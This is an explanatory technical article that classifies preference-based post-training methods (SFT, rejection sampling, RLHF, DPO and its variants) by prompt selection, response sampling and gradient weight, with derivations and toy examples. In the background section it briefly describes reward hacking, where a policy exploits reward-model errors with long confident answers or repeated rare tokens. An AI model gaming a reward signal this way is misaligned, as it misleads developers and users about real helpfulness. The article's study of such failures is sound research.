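# Classifying preference-based post-training methods by prompt selection, response sampling and gradient weighting

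## Preferences, rewards and policy updates: the background

In preference-based post-training, developers adjust an already capable language model so that it produces more of the responses people prefer. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model acquires most of its knowledge by predicting the next piece of text across a very large corpus. After pretraining alone, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B continued it with the right name and then a jumble of dates, treaties and web metadata. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave only the name and the dates of the president's two terms.

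The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns preferences into a numerical reward and trains the model to maximize it, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on the preferences. Both have many variants, and nearly all of these methods use the same kind of update. They choose some prompts, obtain responses, and raise or lower the log-probability of each response according to a weight.

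### The language model as a policy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities along a response $y$ is the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For language models, the policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. An action can be a single token or the entire response. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the entire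 response as the action and the prompt as the only state.

Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so practitioners use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Since a token's log-probability is never positive, long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones regardless of quality, so some methods average over the tokens instead of summing.

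The simplest way to change a policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or by a stronger model, and training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the negative log-probability of each response. The loss covers only the response tokens, so the model is not trained to write users' questions. SFT teaches the question-and-answer format well, but it trains the model only to imitate. The data contain no examples of responses to avoid, and the loss does not rank one acceptable response above another.

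### Preference pairs

A preference pair supplies a comparison between responses, which SFT lacks. It consists of one prompt and two responses, one marked preferred (written $y_w$, for "winner") and the other rejected ($y_l$). These labels are relative, so the preferred response may be wrong and the rejected one may be right, as long as the preferred one is the better of the two. Some labels are collected in more detail. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, people rated each comparison on an eight-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which response won.

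The judge may be a person or another language model. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the earliest documented large-scale use of AI judges in this role. A model read two responses and a written principle, then chose the response that better fitted the principle. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. The bias is harder to notice, because a judge that consistently favours long answers, or answers in its own style, produces a dataset that looks clean but is skewed the same way throughout. Some domains don't need a judge. In mathematics, for example, a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem already form a pair.

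### From preferences to a reward model

People cannot rate every response that a policy produces during training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that RLHF therefore uses a second model, usually also a language model, to predict human comparisons, which limits the amount of human feedback needed. This reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ denotes the model's parameters.

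Comparisons contain no scores, so something has to connect the two. Nearly always it is the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is three points higher has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these chances, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

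Training fits the reward model by making the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. If the preferred response leads by three points, the loss is about 0.05; if it trails by three, the loss is about 3.05. In the usual construction, developers take the fine-tuned language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token into the score. They commonly pass over the data only once, since further passes tend to overfit.

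The Bradley-Terry model is convenient, but its assumptions can be false. It implies that if people usually prefer response A to B, and B to C, then they usually prefer A to C. The combined preferences of people with different tastes may not follow this pattern. Because the model assigns each response a single score, it can represent their disagreement only as noise.

### The objective and the three stages

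With a reward model in hand, one could simply train the policy to score as high as possible. RLHF instead maximises the reward less a penalty:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Training maximizes the average reward of the policy's own responses to prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, minus $\beta$ times the distance the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it stood before preference training. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree exactly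 and large when the policy often produces responses that the reference model would almost never produce. A response that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model contributes 0.69 to the average, and $\beta$ converts that into a penalty in units of reward.

The penalty is used because the reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without the penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well but help no more than short ones, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Researchers at Anthropic split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.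 Both reward models had learned from the same kind of data, so much of the later gain must have come from quirks of the one used to train the policy.

A larger $\beta$ guards against this but leaves less room for improvement. Some developers now omit the penalty, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples.

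The classic RLHF pipeline puts these pieces together in three stages. Lambert describes it as OpenAI carried it out for InstructGPT in 2022, the forerunner of ChatGPT:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on example responses, about 10,000 in that case.
2. Collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts here.
3. Sample responses from the policy, score them with the reward model, and update the policy under the KL penalty. This took another 31,000 prompts.

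The third stage usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that clips its updates to keep each one small. PPO uses a lot of memory. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists four models held in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect from an unfinished response.

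DPO fits the policy directly to a fixed set of preference pairs, using a classification loss derived by rearranging the KL-penalised objective. It needs no separate reward model and, in its standard form, samples no new responses during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reduces the number of models in memory to two, the policy and the reference model.

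### What one gradient step does

Each method trains the model through small changes to its parameters. The log-probability gradient of a response is the direction in parameter space that most increases the response's log-probability. The method multiplies this gradient by a signed number, the gradient weight (many papers say "gradient coefficient"). A positive weight raises the response's probability, a negative weight lowers it, and the size of the weight determines how strongly.

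As a toy example, suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and only three responses are possible. The policy has one adjustable score per response. To get probabilities, it exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum. The table shows the results of two separate gradient steps, each taken from the same starting point with step size 1. One step raises the probability of "Canberra" with a weight of +1, and the other lowers the probability of "I don't know" with a weight of −1.

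| Response | Before | After raising "Canberra" | After lowering "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| "Canberra" | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Raising the probability of "Canberra" lowers that of both other responses, even though the step did not include them, because probabilities sum to one. A negative weight lowers a response's probability but does not determine where that probability goes. In the last column, lowering "I don't know" moves nearly all of the freed probability to "Sydney", the wrong answer, because "Sydney" was already the most likely response.

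In a real model, all responses share the same parameters, so a step that raises the probability of "Canberra" will probably also raise that of "It is Canberra", and it may shift answers to quite different prompts. The probabilities for each prompt must still sum to one, so some responses must become less likely, but which ones do depends on the network as well as on the weights.

### Where the responses come from

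The same weight has different effects on different responses, so it matters which model wrote them. On-policy responses come from the current policy, and off-policy responses come from another model or an older version of the policy. Offline responses come from a dataset completed before training began. RLHF with PPO samples new responses during training, whereas standard DPO uses offline responses.

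Inconsistent use of the term "on-policy" causes confusion. Wang and colleagues count responses from a slightly earlier snapshot of the policy as on-policy. Lambert notes an even looser usage in work on preference data, where "on-policy" often means only that the responses came from the same version of the model, such as the checkpoint at which preference training started. Tülu 3's "on-policy" preference data are on-policy in this looser sense. Under the stricter definitions, such a dataset is offline, and its fixed responses become more outdated with each policy update. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses another classification, first separating online from offline methods and then dividing only the online ones into on-policy and off-policy.

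### The number of named methods

Winata and colleagues list the methods known in 2024 in a table of several dozen rows. Xiao and colleagues name KTO, IPO, CPO, ORPO and SimPO among the successors of DPO alone, each proposed with its own loss function and a reason for preferring it. Anyone choosing a method, or reviewing a paper that proposes another, must decide which differences between them are real.

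The names of post-training methods are a poor guide to how much the methods differ in practice. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models, covering eight algorithms and twenty variants of DPO. Changing the loss function moved results by about one percentage point, while the training paradigm accounted for about ten points and model size for about fifty. The ranking of the algorithms also changed with model size and task. Results from one model family, with at most seven billion parameters, cannot settle the question for every setting. Still, they make it hard to argue that each new loss is a new method in any sense a practitioner should care about. Lambert likewise holds that the choice among DPO's variants matters far less than the starting model and the data.

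Many differences between methods do not matter, and the formulas rarely show which ones do. Two losses that look unrelated may push the same responses in the same direction by nearly the same amount, while two runs with the same loss may diverge because one samples new responses and the other reuses old ones. Wang and colleagues classify methods by how they select prompts, how they obtain responses, and what gradient weight they put on each response.

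## Writing a method's update in the common form

Prompts, responses and weights fit into one formula. Suppose a method takes prompts $x$ from a source $\mathcal{D}$ and obtains a response $y$ to each from a source $\mu$. Its average update then has the direction

$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} w_t(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

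Here $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the token at position $t$, and $w_t$ is that token's gradient weight. When all tokens of a response share one weight $w$, the sum reduces to $w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the kind of step that raised the probability of "Canberra" in the toy example. The same expression appears with a minus sign in papers that minimise a loss instead of maximising an objective.

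Published versions differ in one detail, which is whether they divide the sum by the response's length $|y|$. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does, and most later papers follow it. The division makes each token of a 400-token response count a tenth as much as each token of a 40-token response, whereas without it every token counts the same. It is safer to treat the factor $1/|y|$ as part of the weight, so that a method that averages over tokens and a method that sums over them have different entries.

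### Two rules for finding the weight

To put a method into this form, one differentiates its objective. If the responses come from a fixed dataset, the chain rule is enough. The parameters affect the objective $J$ only through the log-probabilities of the stored responses, so the weight of a response is the derivative of $J$ with respect to that response's log-probability:

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

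If the policy writes the responses itself, a change in the parameters also changes which responses turn up. Suppose each response has a fixed score $f(y)$ and training maximises the average score, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) f(y)$. Nobody can compute this sum, because it runs over every possible response. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, and therefore

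$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it from a few samples. The weight on each response is its score. This estimator, REINFORCE, is the oldest policy-gradient method, and most later ones build on it.

If $f$ is the same number for every response, the left-hand side is zero, because probabilities sum to one. Subtracting the same number from all the scores for a prompt therefore leaves the average update unchanged, as long as that number does not depend on the response. This number is called a baseline, and the score minus the baseline is called the advantage. Subtracting a baseline makes the estimate from a few samples less noisy.

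### Supervised and rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning maximises the log-probability of the responses in a curated dataset. The derivative of a log-probability with respect to itself is 1, so every response has weight 1, whatever its quality. Wang and colleagues point out that pretraining has the same constant weight. The developers' preferences affect training only through their choice of what to put in the dataset.

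Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains on answers sampled from a model instead of answers written by people. Developers use the fine-tuned model to sample several answers to each question in the fine-tuning dataset, then train on the answers whose final result is correct. In the objective, the weight on each answer's log-probability is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If three of eight sampled answers are correct, the update includes the log-probability gradients of those three, and the five wrong answers have no direct effect.

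Online RFT keeps these weights but samples the responses from the current policy, which gives the method a different goal. Because the responses come from the policy and score 1 or 0, the REINFORCE rule applies, and the average update is the gradient of the policy's average accuracy (leaving aside the division by length). It is zero once every response is correct. Offline RFT instead imitates the starting model's correct responses, so its average update is zero once the policy produces those responses in the same proportions as the starting model did.

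### RLHF with a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective from the background section is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, f(y,\theta), \qquad f(y,\theta) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The score now contains the parameters, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \big(\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta\big) f + \sum_y \pi_\theta\, \nabla_\theta f$$

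In the second term, $\nabla_\theta f = -\beta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, since neither the reward nor the reference model depends on $\theta$. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses is zero, so this term vanishes. The first term is the REINFORCE rule again, and it leaves the weight

$$w(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

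The penalty is thus subtracted from the reward, and it grows as the policy comes to favour a response more than the reference model does. With a reward of 2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 2 while the two models give the response the same probability. Once the policy makes the response about 150 times as likely as the reference model does, the log-ratio is 5 and the weight is 1.5. The update depends on how this weight compares with those of other responses to the same prompt, which is why implementations subtract a baseline.

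PPO and its relatives estimate this quantity in more elaborate ways, with a separate weight for each token. Shao and colleagues reduce PPO's weight to the advantage by assuming only one policy update after each round of sampling. The current policy and the sampling policy are then identical, so the importance ratio is 1 and PPO's clipping has no effect. They trained their own model this way, but many implementations make several updates per round.

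### The closed-form optimum and DPO

DPO starts from the same objective but asks where training on it would end. For one prompt, with $\pi$ free to be any distribution over responses, rewrite the objective as a single average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

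The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, the normaliser $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

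To illustrate the effect with the toy example, suppose the reference model has the same starting probabilities as before and the rewards are 0 for "Sydney", 2 for "Canberra" and 1 for "I don't know".

| Response | Reference model | Reward | Weight at the start, less the average reward | Optimum, $\beta = 1$ | Optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.50 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
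| "Canberra" | 0.30 | 2 | +1.2 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | 1 | +0.2 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

At the optimum $\pi^*$, the weight derived for RLHF (the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio) equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for every response to $x$ (1.18 in the example with $\beta = 1$). A weight that is equal for all responses acts like a baseline, so the average update is zero and training stops.

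With three responses, computing $Z(x)$ takes a moment. A language model with 100,000 tokens to choose from has $10^{500}$ possible responses of length 100, so nobody can use the optimum directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round this. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

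The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both. It cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Removing the normaliser loses nothing important. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. They also prove that, if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, each reward function can be represented by some policy, up to such an added amount.

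DPO now puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible, just as one would fit a reward model. The expression inside $\sigma$ becomes the margin $m$, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and the method maximises $\log \sigma(m)$. The pairs come from a dataset, so the chain rule gives the weights. The derivative of $\log \sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(-m)$. The margin rises by $\beta$ for each unit of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and falls by $\beta$ for each unit of $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. Hence

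$$w(x,y_w) = +\beta\, \sigma(-m), \qquad w(x,y_l) = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)$$

Training usually begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so every margin is 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, each pair's weights are then +0.05 and −0.05. A pair that the policy has learned to order correctly, with a margin of 2, has weights of about ±0.012, while a pair with a margin of −2 has weights of about ±0.088. The gradient in the original paper's main text is correct, but the derivation in its appendix has the two terms inside the sigmoid in the wrong order, which would give the largest weights to the pairs with the largest margins.

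### The entries side by side

The weights in this table multiply the gradient of the whole response's log-probability, summed over its tokens. If an implementation averages over tokens instead, each weight also has a factor of $1/|y|$.

| Method | Source of prompts | Source of responses | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Curated dataset | The same dataset | $1$ |
| RFT | Fine-tuning dataset | Fine-tuned model, sampled before training | $1$ if correct, $0$ if wrong |
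| Online RFT | Fine-tuning dataset | Current policy | $1$ if correct, $0$ if wrong |
| RLHF with KL penalty | Set of prompts without responses | Current policy | $r - \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, less any baseline |
| DPO, preferred response | Preference dataset | Preference dataset | $+\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ |
| DPO, rejected response | Preference dataset | Preference dataset | $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ |

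In DPO as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, both responses come from the reference model. Developers who reuse a public dataset often have no access to the model that generated its responses. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model on the preferred responses, to bring it closer to the data.

Shao and colleagues give a variant of DPO's weight that is easy to mistake for the original. They divide each log-ratio by the response's length and leave the factor $\beta$ out of the weight. Omitting $\beta$ only rescales all the weights by the same factor, but dividing by length changes the margin and therefore the relative weights of long and short responses. The result is a different method, although it is still called DPO.

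### How the form developed

Shao and colleagues proposed the formula to explain why some ways of training a mathematical model worked better than others. They described each method by its data source, its reward function, and the algorithm that turns data and reward into a "gradient coefficient". They treated questions and answers together as one data source. They compared supervised fine-tuning, both kinds of RFT, DPO, PPO, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that the paper introduced, and concluded that all of these are full or simplified forms of reinforcement learning.

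Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, adopt the formula and use it to challenge the division, common in earlier surveys, between online reinforcement learning methods such as PPO and offline methods that resemble supervised learning, such as DPO. They separate the algorithm from the data, since DPO can run online if a human or automatic evaluator can compare fresh responses during training. They describe a method by its model, data, feedback and algorithm, and they sort algorithms by whether one update needs a single response, a pair or a longer list. Their survey also includes methods that improve a model's answers without training it, for instance by rewriting the prompt, but the formula does not cover these because they have no gradient.

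A different factorisation comes from Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*. They write the update as a product of four interchangeable parts:

$$\mathbb{1}_{\mathrm{stable}} \cdot \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{den}}} \cdot \hat{A} \cdot \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$$

The first part is a mask that switches off updates considered unsafe, as PPO's clipping does. The second divides by a probability, the third is the advantage, and the fourth is the gradient of the probability itself rather than of its logarithm. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the product translates into a gradient weight of

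$$w = \mathbb{1}_{\mathrm{stable}} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{den}}} \cdot \hat{A}$$

Lv and colleagues write $\pi_{ref}$ for the denominator and call it the reference policy, which can be confusing because it is usually not the frozen model in the KL penalty. For PPO it is the model that sampled the response, so the fraction is the importance ratio. For supervised fine-tuning it is the current policy, so the fraction and the weight are both 1. Some methods that train on other models' responses lack the original probabilities and set the denominator to 1. The weight then contains the factor $\pi_\theta$, so a token the policy gives a 1% chance counts one hundredth as much as it would in supervised fine-tuning. This is a large difference for demonstrations meant to teach something new, and writing the update as a four-part product makes it easy to see.

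The same paper derives these parts from one objective, which rewards good responses and penalises divergence from a set of demonstrations. The authors use it to justify an algorithm that switches between supervised and reinforcement learning according to how often the policy already succeeds. Their list of methods includes supervised fine-tuning, PPO, GRPO and recent mixtures of supervised and reinforcement learning, but not DPO. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) noticed the omission and added DPO in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*.

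Wang and colleagues split the data source into prompts and responses, which together with weights make up their three headings. Their survey first appeared in July 2024, and the current version also covers work from 2025. The split is an improvement because it separates two decisions that a single heading would combine. A developer can drop questions that the policy always answers correctly without changing how it samples answers, or sample more answers per question without changing the questions.

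Wang and colleagues apply all three headings in full only to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. For these methods, they divide the weight further into the importance ratio, the shaping and normalisation of the advantage, length normalisation, and regularisation. They cover on-policy RLHF and repeated rounds of DPO in a separate chapter. They sort offline DPO methods by how the responses are produced, how the method represents reward, how it regularises the policy, and whether it merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning.

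The table above therefore goes beyond the survey's own arrangement by applying the three headings to offline DPO. This is safe because the chain rule still gives the weights. For example, merging DPO with supervised fine-tuning adds $\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ to the objective for some constant $\lambda$. The weight of the preferred response becomes $\beta\,\sigma(-m) + \lambda$, and the weight of the rejected response does not change.

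### Rival classifications

Other authors sort the same methods by something other than the update. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, begin with the objective. Their general form, $\Psi$PO, is

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\Big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

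Here $p^*$ is the true probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function of that probability, and $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$. If $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the inverse of the logistic function, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, then $\Psi(p^*)$ is the difference between the two rewards. The objective then equals the RLHF objective plus a constant, so RLHF, DPO and this version of $\Psi$PO have the same optimal policy.

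The analysis shows that the KL penalty stops working when preferences are certain. If people always prefer $y$ to $y'$, then $q = 1$ and $\Psi(q)$ is infinite, so the optimal policy never produces $y'$, however large $\tau$ is. Small datasets can make preferences look certain when they aren't. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, three independent labels will all favour it with a probability of 51%, and a single label always makes the preference look certain.

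Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose setting $\Psi$ to the identity, which gives identity preference optimization (IPO). Because $\Psi$ then stays between 0 and 1, the log-ratios of two responses can differ by at most $1/\tau$ at the optimum. They also suggest that RLHF is less affected than DPO in practice because its reward model underfits the data and so never reaches infinite rewards. DPO's gradient weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, gives some sign of the problem because it is positive at every finite margin. But finding how far the policy will go requires solving for the optimum, and $\Psi$PO is better suited to that.

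*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) uses the name $\Psi$PO for a different formula: the average, over stored preference pairs, of a convex function of the policy's margin. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) attributes an expression of that kind to another framework, generalized preference optimization (GPO). In the original $\Psi$PO, the function transforms people's preference probabilities instead, and one of the two responses comes from the policy. Raheja and Pochhi's formula yields DPO, IPO and other pairwise losses directly, but does not cover a policy that learns from a reward model's scores.

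Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, classify methods by the quantity that the loss tries to match. Their framework, UDRRA, has four cases:

- The policy's distribution matches a target distribution. PPO belongs here.
- The implicit reward matches the true reward, which requires the normaliser.
- The difference between two implicit rewards matches the true difference, so the normaliser cancels.
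- The implied probability of a preference matches the observed preferences. DPO belongs here.

Each case requires less from the feedback than the one before. Matching a reward requires a trustworthy score for every response, whereas matching preferences requires only labels. This can help a developer decide what data to collect. A developer who scores responses with a reward model and then records only which of two scored higher discards the size of the difference, so scores of 5.1 and 5.0 produce the same label as scores of 9 and 1. The gradient weight of a DPO pair does not show that this information was discarded.

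Zhao and colleagues make a finer division, breaking more than ten offline variants of DPO into seven components: length normalisation, the function applied to the margin, a required minimum lead for the preferred response (the "home advantage"), the reference policy, scaling that depends on the example, rejection sampling of the data, and an added supervised loss. Of these, DPO itself uses only the logistic function and a fine-tuned reference model. SimPO uses length normalisation, the logistic function and a minimum lead, but no reference model.

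This inventory shows overlaps that the original papers did not mention. ORPO compares the odds $p/(1-p)$ of two responses, where $p$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. A small change in $\log p$ changes the log-odds by $1/(1-p)$ times as much. For responses with similar probabilities, the preference part of ORPO's loss is therefore close to a DPO loss with length normalisation, no reference model, and a scaling factor that depends on the rejected response. SimPO later presented length normalisation as one of its main ideas, and according to Zhao and colleagues, nobody had pointed out the connection.

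The components are less distinct than a table of ticks and crosses suggests. Zhao and colleagues argue that SimPO's minimum lead is better understood as an imaginary reference policy that favours the preferred response by the same amount in every pair. On that reading, SimPO has a reference and its entries in two columns change, but its gradient weights stay the same. When two descriptions of a method disagree in this way, comparing the gradient weights shows whether they describe different training. The component scheme is still the quicker way to understand a new variant of DPO, although it does not cover PPO.

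### What the formula leaves out

The formula fits nearly every method because the chain rule guarantees a fit for any loss that depends on the parameters through the log-probabilities of responses. A badly designed loss fits as well as a good one, so we may learn little about a method from the fact that it fits. The formula also omits at least three things that affect the outcome of training.

One is where the reward came from. A weight of 1 looks the same whether an expert wrote the response, a program checked it, or an unreliable judge approved it. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that every method they compare relies fully on its reward signal. They add that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning steps, are wrong. Their scheme lists the reward function separately, as Gao and colleagues list feedback, but the division into prompts, responses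 and weights includes the reward only as part of the weight. Anyone using that division should therefore also record the reward's source.

The formula describes a single step, so it also omits where training ends, and methods that begin alike can end far apart. At the first step of DPO every margin is 0, so runs with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ have the same weights apart from a constant factor. The weights later shrink at different points in the two runs. They fall to about a quarter of their initial size when the margin reaches 2, which requires the log-ratios of the two responses to differ by 20 with $\beta = 0.1$ but only by 4 with $\beta = 0.5$. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training. Since developers normally stop a run long before any optimum, the constraint in the derivation may never apply to the model they release.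 We can recover some of this information by writing the weight as a function of the policy and finding where the average update becomes zero, as with the two kinds of RFT. That calculation assumes a policy that can represent any distribution, so a real network may not end up where it predicts.

The formula also omits the optimiser. Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSprop, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so doubling every weight barely changes the step. In plain gradient ascent, it would double the step. The formula also leaves out the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes over the data and the number of updates between rounds of sampling. The simplified weight for PPO depends on that last number.

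These are good reasons not to read the table of weights as a ranking of methods, but the formula helps test claims about how methods relate. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, rewrites DPO as REINFORCE with a reward of +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one, and calls the factor $\sigma(-m)$ the only difference. The weights fit that description, but the response column shows another difference, because REINFORCE requires samples from the current policy and standard DPO uses a fixed dataset. Without such samples, DPO's update does not estimate the gradient of the policy's average reward.

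The size of the weight matters as well as its sign. Rafailov and colleagues tried a method that raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, with constant weights of +1 and −1. On summarisation, the model repeated the word "when" over and over. The weights had the same signs as in DPO, but they did not shrink for pairs that the model already ordered correctly.

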